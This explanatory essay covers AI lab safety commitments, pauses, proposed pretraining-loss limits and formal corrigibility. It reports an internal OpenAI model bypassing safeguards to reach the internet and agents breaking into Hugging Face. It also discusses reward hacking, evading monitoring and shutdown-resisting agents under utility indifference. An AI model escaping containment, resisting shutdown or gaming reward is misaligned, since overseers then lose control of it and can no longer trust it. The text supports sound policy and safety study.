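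Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it does not regard as binding. Some are fairly checkable. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal that Anthropic set in February 2026, which was to find ways around its own biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its findings with those of the outsiders between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The company judged the result itself, and failure would not have required it to stop anything.

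The current version, dated 8 July 2026, keeps this arrangement. Its promises about delay apply only to "highly capable" models and depend largely on what competitors do. GovAI also considers it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not provide the safeguards it promises unconditionally.

Suppose a new model needs protection from government spies that Anthropic cannot provide, and two competitors are equally advanced and equally exposed. Under the first version, Anthropic would pause unless it invoked an exception for emergencies. Under the current version, it could continue if it explained the danger in a risk report.

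Anthropic's reasons concern both when a pause would start and when it would end. It had expected thresholds to produce agreement about when a model was dangerous, but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity", where tests could not show whether the risk was low or high. It could still take precautions itself, as it had with biological weapons, but uncertain evidence did little to persuade others to join in. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build, so a company that had promised to pause until it had them might never resume. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that RAND's highest security standard, meant to resist the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

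Anthropic could have solved the problem by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily. It chose not to, saying this would undermine the spirit of the policy. That is a point in its favour, because outsiders would have found a loose definition much harder to notice than a deleted promise.

GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it might mean stopping. It compares three options Anthropic had. The company could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used its exception for competitors, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. GovAI prefers the third option, although its first reaction to the change was negative and it still thinks that losing the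 commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. It also fears that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

### The charge of a broken promise

Some people concluded from the rewrite that Anthropic had let its promise look more binding than it was. The policy had always allowed for revision and had contained an exception for competitors since 2023, though that exception was in a footnote. GovAI notes that many people thought the pause commitment was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

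Anthropic changed its promise to pause before the higher levels, where a pause was most likely, applied, so "withdrawn" is more accurate than "broken". The difference matters little to anyone who relied on the promise, such as an employee who may have joined the company because of it or a legislator who may have thought a law less urgent. The weakness was the amendment rule, which let Anthropic rewrite the policy alone and with immediate effect, at a time when Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out the next research threshold with its own tests. If the original policy had required a year's notice before any weakening, the pause commitment would have remained in force until February 2027.

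### Exceptions for rivals

Any developer that promises to pause on its own runs the risk that a competitor will carry on. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both address this problem in their 2025 frameworks, and Anthropic has addressed it in three ways.

| Policy | What rivals must do | What the company may or will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scale so recklessly that a global catastrophe is likely and imminent | It may loosen its own restrictions |
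| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass one of its thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards, and will press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Adopt stronger safeguards, or fall clearly behind | It will adopt stronger safeguards too |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its requirements, if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm |
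| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Its own adoption may depend on theirs |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check. It requires the company to confirm rigorously what the competitor has done, acknowledge publicly that it is changing its safeguards, and keep them more protective than the competitor's. A release and an acknowledgement are both public, although only OpenAI can judge the effect on overall risk. Google DeepMind's clause identifies no triggering event. The company correctly notes that some safeguards do little for society unless everyone applies them, but an outsider could not tell when the condition was met or how many companies would have to decline to apply them.

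Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply when a competitor was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Outsiders could not check this condition because they cannot see unreleased models, and Karnofsky's escape clause has the same weakness. Under the 2026 version, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same, whereas previously it would start from strong safeguards and relax them if competitors' safeguards lagged. If all the leading companies adopted the new default, each could wait indefinitely for the others while complying fully with its own policy.

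The alternative condition, a clear lead, will rarely justify a long pause if developers are only a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead uses up its lead by pausing for three months, and the condition then no longer holds, whether or not the safeguards are ready.

### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

The two pauses that OpenAI announced in 2026 had more to do with security than with any of these clauses. On 18 August, four weeks after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a pause, Axios reported that month. It covered only some reinforcement learning and had a fixed length of two weeks.

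The September pause was broader. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

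No published criterion seems to have required either pause. The triggers in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are levels of ability, not escapes from containment. The framework does require a halt at the Critical level, and in August OpenAI thought its unreleased Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. But that halt would have covered further development and lasted until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. A two-week stop to some reinforcement learning matches neither that scope nor that duration. OpenAI's rule that staff must pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes is closer to what happened in September, but it applies to that activity, not to every model of that strength.

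OpenAI's judgment had become more cautious. In June, its responders had advised that the test that led to the Hugging Face attack did not need to stop, but in September the company stopped its strongest models over limited internet access. Because it had no written trigger for a pause, it could have carried on in September without breaking a promise, and outsiders cannot predict what it will do next time. If OpenAI had also published a release condition listing the new controls when the pause began, an evaluator could have checked on 1 October whether each one was working.

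### Anthropic's delays and waiting period

On 30 November Amodei announced several measures, and press reports conflated some of them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. Amodei's essay distinguishes a delay to pretraining from a pause in releases and limits on internal use. It also adds a new waiting period and proposes a legal one.

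| Measure | What stops | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed pretraining | Pretraining of the next model | A decision to require a higher standard of alignment and security | At least six weeks, until January, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Paused releases | General release of new frontier models | Misuse filters below the standard Anthropic wanted | Better filters |
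| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model by staff | Unfinished testing and controls | Stronger monitoring and controls |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to improve future ones | The end of training for a model that "advances the frontier" | 14 days |
| Proposed legal wait | Use of a much more capable model to improve future ones | A model with "significantly greater capabilities" | 60 to 90 days at first, or longer if an agency decides |

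Amodei stressed that Anthropic delayed pretraining "proactively", not because of an incident or credible suspicion of one. So no trigger caused the delay. Anthropic had concluded earlier that month that it had met its threshold for automated research, but meeting that threshold requires work on security and monitoring, not a slower schedule.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Nolan adds that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. However, counting fixed issues is easier than judging alignment. Release depends on Anthropic itself being satisfied, and the company has not published the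 standard it wants to reach by January.

It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause on this scale. The same suspicion applied to OpenAI in 2023. To check it in Anthropic's case, an evaluator inside the company could compare the training schedule from before it decided on the delay with how it used its chips in November and December.

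### Undefined terms in the 14-day wait

Anthropic promises to wait 14 days "after training" any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it in work meant to make later models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the wording. The length of the wait is exact, but most of the promise's other wording is open to interpretation.

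"The frontier" could mean the best model in the world or Anthropic's own best. If it means the best in the world, a model that greatly improves on Anthropic's previous one but only matches a competitor's would not require a wait, even though it could speed up Anthropic's research just as much.

The size of the advance matters too, especially in the legal proposal, which would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. Suppose that "significantly" means at least five points on some capability index, and that a company whose last model to complete a wait scored 150 then trains models scoring 153, 156 and 159. If each model is compared with the one before it, none of the three triggers a wait, even though the company has gained nine points. Comparing each with the last model that completed a wait would trigger one for the model scoring 156.

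"After training" makes it unclear when the 14 days start. A model may finish pretraining in March and its later training in April. If the 14 days start when pretraining ends, they are over before the model is complete. If they start when all training ends, researchers would still be allowed to use an unfinished version (a checkpoint) during March.

The purpose of the research may be the hardest term to apply. A model that writes code for filtering training data is improving future models, while one that searches for security flaws is not. But much work is harder to classify. A better way of making a model follow instructions, for example, helps with both safety and usefulness. Amodei also calls the wait an experiment, but does not say how long it will run or what result would lead Anthropic to lengthen or abandon it.

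A proposal from earlier in November shows that most of these terms can be defined. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would have developers file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that identifies one exact set of weights. For a fixed number of days after the filing, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the developer could continue training the checkpoint but otherwise use it only for safety testing. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, which addresses the problem of small steps. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

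This version is stricter than Amodei's because it bars all internal use except testing. It is also easier to enforce, since an auditor with access to usage logs can see whether anyone ran a given checkpoint. Under Anthropic's rule, the auditor would also have to work out what the researchers were trying to achieve. Neither version defines "substantially more capable," so annawang's still requires some judgment. It also includes a penalty for developers who wrongly claim that a model is not covered.

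A wait also has to be long enough for evaluators to find problems. Fourteen days contain ten working days, which is how long METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR ran only a few tests itself in that time. annawang argues that waits may need to get longer because some problems in more capable models take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many agents work together or a task lasts for weeks.

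### How much time the waits would buy

Häggström, a critic of the race to build superintelligence, makes a generous estimate of how much time the 14-day wait could gain. If there are six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop it, and if nothing improves during each wait, the total gain is 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same assumptions, the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days.

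Research continues during a wait, however, as staff carry on with the previous AI model, which may be only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) accounts for this by using a forecasting model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, or about 2.6 days per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days, or 2.1 per day. At the second rate, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months, and probably more, since the delay per day of waiting falls as the wait gets longer.

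Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every small model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent evidence.

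In September, Amodei said he believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. The modelled waits are all much shorter than a year. The AI Futures Project has discussed a much longer wait, in which companies could do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier.

The six-week delay to pretraining seems to have an even smaller effect. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Other research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November. But the delay's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before the run, and a company could make good use of six weeks for that even if dangerous abilities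 arrived on almost the same date.

### The argument over a small first step

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a complete stop both infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He relies instead on a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a precaution is practical and others copy it. He tells people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A short wait fits this strategy because competitors could easily copy it. Amodei also argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

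The wait is still much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer period without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. He had compared Amodei's September plan to a driver heading towards a canyon in fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50 but should stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the slower speed to 85 km/h.

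Häggström's principle is compelling if a company makes the outcome less likely by stopping. Amodei's position depends on the opposite assumption, that a less careful competitor would take Anthropic's place and the danger would be the same or worse. The length of the wait is irrelevant to this disagreement, which is about how competitors and governments would respond to a unilateral stop. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a joint agreement, but would resume slowly if negotiations failed. He still considers the 14-day wait useful practice.

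Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the strategy behind the wait. He argues that a company that races to superintelligence in order to lead on safety draws others into both races, and that Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate. He also argues that Amodei weakens the case for staying at the front by conceding that a company can influence others without being in the lead, though less strongly.

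To address the problem of competitors, Amodei wants a law that blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This closely resembles the commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would apply to every company, and it is consistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping it. It also has the same gaps, because someone would have to define the thresholds and decide which improvements correspond to them. CyberScoop reports that Amodei prefers this approach to limits on the computing power used for research, because it rewards companies for making their models safer, and that he suggested a federal centre could determine when a pause is warranted. Lifland prefers the limits on computing power, because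 the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about whether a particular model is safe.

Amodei's essay still contains one promise to stop outright. If Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, he writes, "we would stop". He does not say what evidence would lead the company to that belief, who would decide, or whether stopping would mean ending training, releases or both.

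## Pretraining loss as a shared limit

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it could not build AI safely, OpenAI proposed a limit for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted by Downes (2026) in a short commentary of the same title. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman added that the limits can rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

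Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits, and he is right that no company could break it as written.

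The measure comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist published on 22 November. It proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reports that people defending the essay quickly replied that it wasn't a specific proposal. The criterion is therefore still a draft, and its flaws can still be fixed.

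### Loss and perplexity

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score the result. A tester takes a piece of text and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The tester then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages them:

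Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity = e^Loss

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one. Suppose a line of code has three tokens, "total", "=" and "0", and the model gave them probabilities of 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are 1.386, 0.223 and 0.693. They add up to 2.303, and dividing by three gives a loss of about 0.77 and a perplexity of about 2.15. The model was as uncertain as if it had chosen between 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

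Small differences in loss compound over a long text. When a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70, the probability it typically assigns to the right token rises only from 47 to 50 percent, but the model becomes about 400 times as likely to produce a 100-token passage exactly.

Pachocki has good reasons for wanting to use pretraining loss. It summarises a broad range of abilities, doesn't saturate the way ordinary tests do, and can be measured before the later training that may make a model dangerous. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute total does not. This matters because, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

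### The published series

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, and that its figures from GPT-3.5 onwards are measured on internal code that it keeps out of training. The rounded losses below are Pachocki's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The three-decimal figures come from a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

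| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | About 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. By extrapolating, he expects more large changes at 0.68 to 0.70, but writes "I don't know what those capabilities will be" and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

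Nobody has named a limit. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where surprises may come, and Pachocki does not propose it as a limit. A sensible limit might be somewhat higher, so that developers stop before any surprises, but OpenAI's internal model has already covered nearly half the distance from 0.76 to 0.70.

### How fast loss is falling

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that OpenAI's loss has been falling about 7.1 times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. They fitted a line with two straight segments to the published losses, plotted by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it. They left the unreleased internal model out of the fit.

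The ratio is less certain than it looks, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. The earlier segment averages the drop of 0.08 in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the following years, when loss barely moved. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Starting the line at GPT-4 would make the earlier slope flatter and the acceleration larger.

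The break may also have a mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep segment is partly a company catching up, and it should flatten. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out text.

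Anthropic's figures, published in December, also show loss falling faster. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. Because Anthropic uses different test data from OpenAI, the acceleration is unlikely to be an artefact. But Anthropic's loss is falling only about 2.4 times as fast as before, which supports gw's view that some of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up.

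The rate at which loss falls determines how long developers have to agree on a limit. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and nearly two and a half years to reach 0.68.

### Why two companies' scores don't compare

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's cofounder and chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes the publication of OpenAI's figures, gives Anthropic's own, and lists three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. He also warns that the two companies' scales are not comparable, because each measures loss on its own code. If a limit of 0.70 applied to both without adjustment, Anthropic would have broken it with its first Claude.

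Part of the problem is that loss per token depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same short passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens add up to 9.1. If one company splits the passage into 10 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.91, the same as GPT-4. If the other splits it into 13, its model has a loss of 0.70 and appears to have reached the range that worries Pachocki. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic does use more tokens per word than OpenAI, so it would reach a limit on loss per token sooner. This is easy to correct by dividing the total by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on how the text is split.

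Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily learning more biology. Because results on one kind of text may not carry over to others, Magnusson and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well language models predict text from 546 sources of English and code. OpenAI's score comes from a single company's code, so a rival model trained mostly on scientific papers could look weaker than it is.

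Outsiders cannot check either company's figures because the test text is private. OpenAI has a reason to keep it private, since a model trained on the test code would predict it too well. But a company under a loss limit would then choose the text, run the measurement and report the score itself.

### Gains that loss doesn't register

Kaplan's strongest evidence against a loss limit is that models with nearly the same loss had very different abilities, which he measured with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 and Faisal both report the figures.

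| Model | Loss, on its developer's scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The scores of OpenAI's models rose 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while loss fell by 0.002. They rose another 27 points between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 176.4, while loss fell by 0.141. The earlier gain came mostly from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so cannot affect pretraining loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model with low loss is at least fairly capable, but that capable models can also have high loss.

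GPT-4.5 is a slightly unfair example, because OpenAI had not trained it to reason as it had o3. With the same training, GPT-4.5 would probably have been the stronger model. Someone who wants to limit what a model could become, not just what it can do now, might therefore have been right to stop GPT-4.5 first. But that doesn't justify missing o3, which had already become much more capable than GPT-4o without triggering the limit.

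### What a cap would encourage

Under a loss limit, a developer would want its loss to look high. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to raise it without weakening the finished model. Developers usually shrink the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) towards the end of pretraining, which lowers loss, and they could change how they do this. They could also train the model partly on a different objective, or let the format of the test text drift from what the model is used to. These changes would do little commercial harm, because customers don't pay for pretraining loss. By contrast, a company could only look worse on a capability index by selling a worse product or lying.

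A model can be more accurate than another and still have a higher loss. Suppose two models must each choose between two tokens. The first gives its preferred token a probability of 0.6 and is right 70 percent of the time, for a loss of 0.63. The second gives its preferred token 0.99 and is right 80 percent of the time, but its loss is 0.93 because it is so confident when it is wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model. A company could therefore raise a model's loss by making it overconfident, then correct the overconfidence later.

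Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim replies that perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial.

Kaplan also argues that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and if it designs the reward badly in even one, intense training can teach a model to pursue reward instead of doing what people want. He supports this with results from an automated audit of four models that went through later training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, and the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored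 highest at 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test. The audit also compares models of different sizes, not models with different amounts of reinforcement learning. It therefore shows at most that stronger pretrained models behaved better, not that heavier reinforcement learning makes a weak model behave worse. The argument about incentives is more convincing, because OpenAI has already shown with o1 and o3 how much a developer can gain without better pretraining. That argument also applies to Anthropic, whose six-week delay covers pretraining but not reinforcement learning.

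OpenAI, on the other hand, is concerned that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has published an experiment that compares the two dangers.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Kaplan's points, that developers could use the time at a limit to find better training methods. If methods kept improving at METR's recent rate while a company waited a year at 0.70, its next run could reach about 0.54 and pass several later limits at once. However, a developer can measure loss throughout a run, so a rule could require it to stop at each limit during the run.

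### The unknown floor and the missing link to danger

No model can reach a loss of zero on real text, because some of it is unpredictable, such as whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "sum". Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, or floor, for OpenAI's code. If the floor were 0.60, a model that improved from 0.76 to 0.70 would have eliminated more than a third of its avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same improvement would eliminate only 13 percent. Evenly spaced limits could therefore represent very uneven steps in ability, and no model would reach a limit below the floor.

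Loss also has no fixed relationship to any particular danger, because it is an average over every token. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on following a difficult argument, and a new model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1 to 90 percent. Its loss falls by 0.0045. If another model instead raises the probability of the easiest half of all tokens from 90 to 95 percent, its loss falls by 0.027, six times as much. A model that has learned to do science may therefore show a smaller drop in loss than one that has learned to format code.

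The historical record has the same gap. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People now know that notable mathematics appeared at a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's scale, but they can't infer from that the loss at which a model could design a pathogen or run a research programme. 机器之心 adds that METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index when loss began to fall faster, so even the average relationship between loss and the index isn't stable.

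### What a usable limit would need

A shared limit would first need a common test text that no developer has trained on. Published text would soon end up in training data, so an independent body would have to gather new text, keep it secret and replace it regularly. Each time, it could test a few older models on both the old and new text to make the scores comparable. The text should cover many subjects, as Paloma's does, and somebody would have to decide how much each subject counts. If code made up half the score, a company specialising in code would reach the limit sooner.

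The same body or another would have to take the measurements. Neither of OpenAI's essays includes outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief, while Kaplan recommends evaluators who work inside the companies. Both companies have already committed to having such evaluators, 机器之心 reports. The evaluators would need to test the actual pretrained model, check how the developer ended pretraining, and confirm that the developer hadn't moved ordinary text prediction into a later stage to keep it out of the count.

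A companion measure would have to cover later training. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the obvious candidate, and a limit could apply when a model crosses the cut-off on either measure. Suppose, for illustration, that the cut-offs were a loss below 0.80 or a capability score above 145. GPT-4.5 would trigger neither, o3 would trigger the limit through its capability score, and GPT-6.2 Astra would trigger it through both. Loss would give earlier warning, while the index would reflect capabilities added by reinforcement learning. Kaplan would replace the single cap with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

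Finally, the limit needs a number. Any limit above 0.732 on OpenAI's scale would require OpenAI to stop using or improving a model it already has, so the company has a reason to prefer a lower limit. Mowshowitz thinks it is fine if companies' scores aren't comparable at first, because the trend within one company matters most. Each company could then promise not to go more than, say, 0.03 below its current best. But since March 2023, OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.18 and Anthropic's by about 0.09, each on its own scale. A further 0.03 would be a sixth of OpenAI's progress and a third of Anthropic's, so the same promise would allow Anthropic about twice as large an advance.

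### Whether low loss means "smarter than people"

Altman and Brockman compare loss with IQ, but a loss of 0.76 doesn't rank a model against people the way an IQ of 130 places someone above about 98 percent of the population. To get such a ranking, OpenAI could ask programmers to assign probabilities to each token of its code, but a brilliant programmer might do badly, since the task rewards guessing a colleague's exact wording as much as understanding the program.

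Pachocki links loss to intelligence on the grounds that most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict, and later methods mainly harness that ability. This may well be true, and it would explain why loss has tracked progress so well over the long run, but it doesn't identify the loss at which a model overtakes people. At a loss near 0.76, OpenAI's models were smarter than people in one respect, solving mathematical problems that had defeated experts, but not in another, since Pachocki says they do not yet drive a research programme themselves.

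The original proposal also allows the limits to rise as people become more capable, for example with better tools. Pretraining loss doesn't measure human ability, so someone would have to decide how much to change the loss limit as that ability improves.

Replacing "smarter than people" with a loss limit would therefore change which models the proposal covers. The limit would apply to a pretrained model with very low loss that cannot yet follow instructions, although few people would call it smarter than they are. It would miss a small model that reinforcement learning had made better than any human scientist, which is the kind of model Altman and Brockman want to limit.

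## Measurable targets in safety research

OpenAI's proposal for common limits requires measuring how capable a model is and how well people can oversee it. OpenAI's first suggested condition for passing a limit is that models remain monitorable, which roughly means that people can tell what the models are doing. Safety researchers have been turning aims like this into definitions and scores for more than a decade.

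### Corrigibility as a formal definition

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". A goal-seeking system has reason not to cooperate, because almost any goal is harder to reach once someone has switched the system off or changed its goals.

To make the idea precise, Soares and colleagues studied an agent with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function, the formula by which the agent ranks outcomes, that would make it behave well. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises their five requirements:

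- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It does not cause anyone to press it.
- Any new agents it creates are corrigible too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The second and third requirements are hard to meet together. An agent that values its task more than shutting down will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button, while one that values shutting down more will try to get someone to press it.

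The best-known attempt to balance the two is *utility indifference*. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would simply take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues applied the same idea to the button by compensating the agent for a press:

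Utility without a press = value of the task

Utility after a press = value of shutting down + f

f = expected value of the task without a press − expected value of shutting down after one

Suppose the task is worth 100 to the agent and shutting down is worth 5. Then f, the amount added to the value of shutting down, is 95. The agent gets 100 either way, so it has no reason to block the button or to get it pressed. If the programmers mistakenly set f to 90, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown, and if they set it to 100, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed.

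The proposal fails on the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent builds a helper program, and giving the helper its own shutdown routine lowers the agent's utility by 1. Without the routine, the helper keeps running after a press, and shutting down is worth 0 instead of 5. But f then rises from 95 to 100 to make up the difference. The agent is therefore 1 unit better off without the routine, so it leaves it out. For the same reason, it would have no incentive to repair a broken button.

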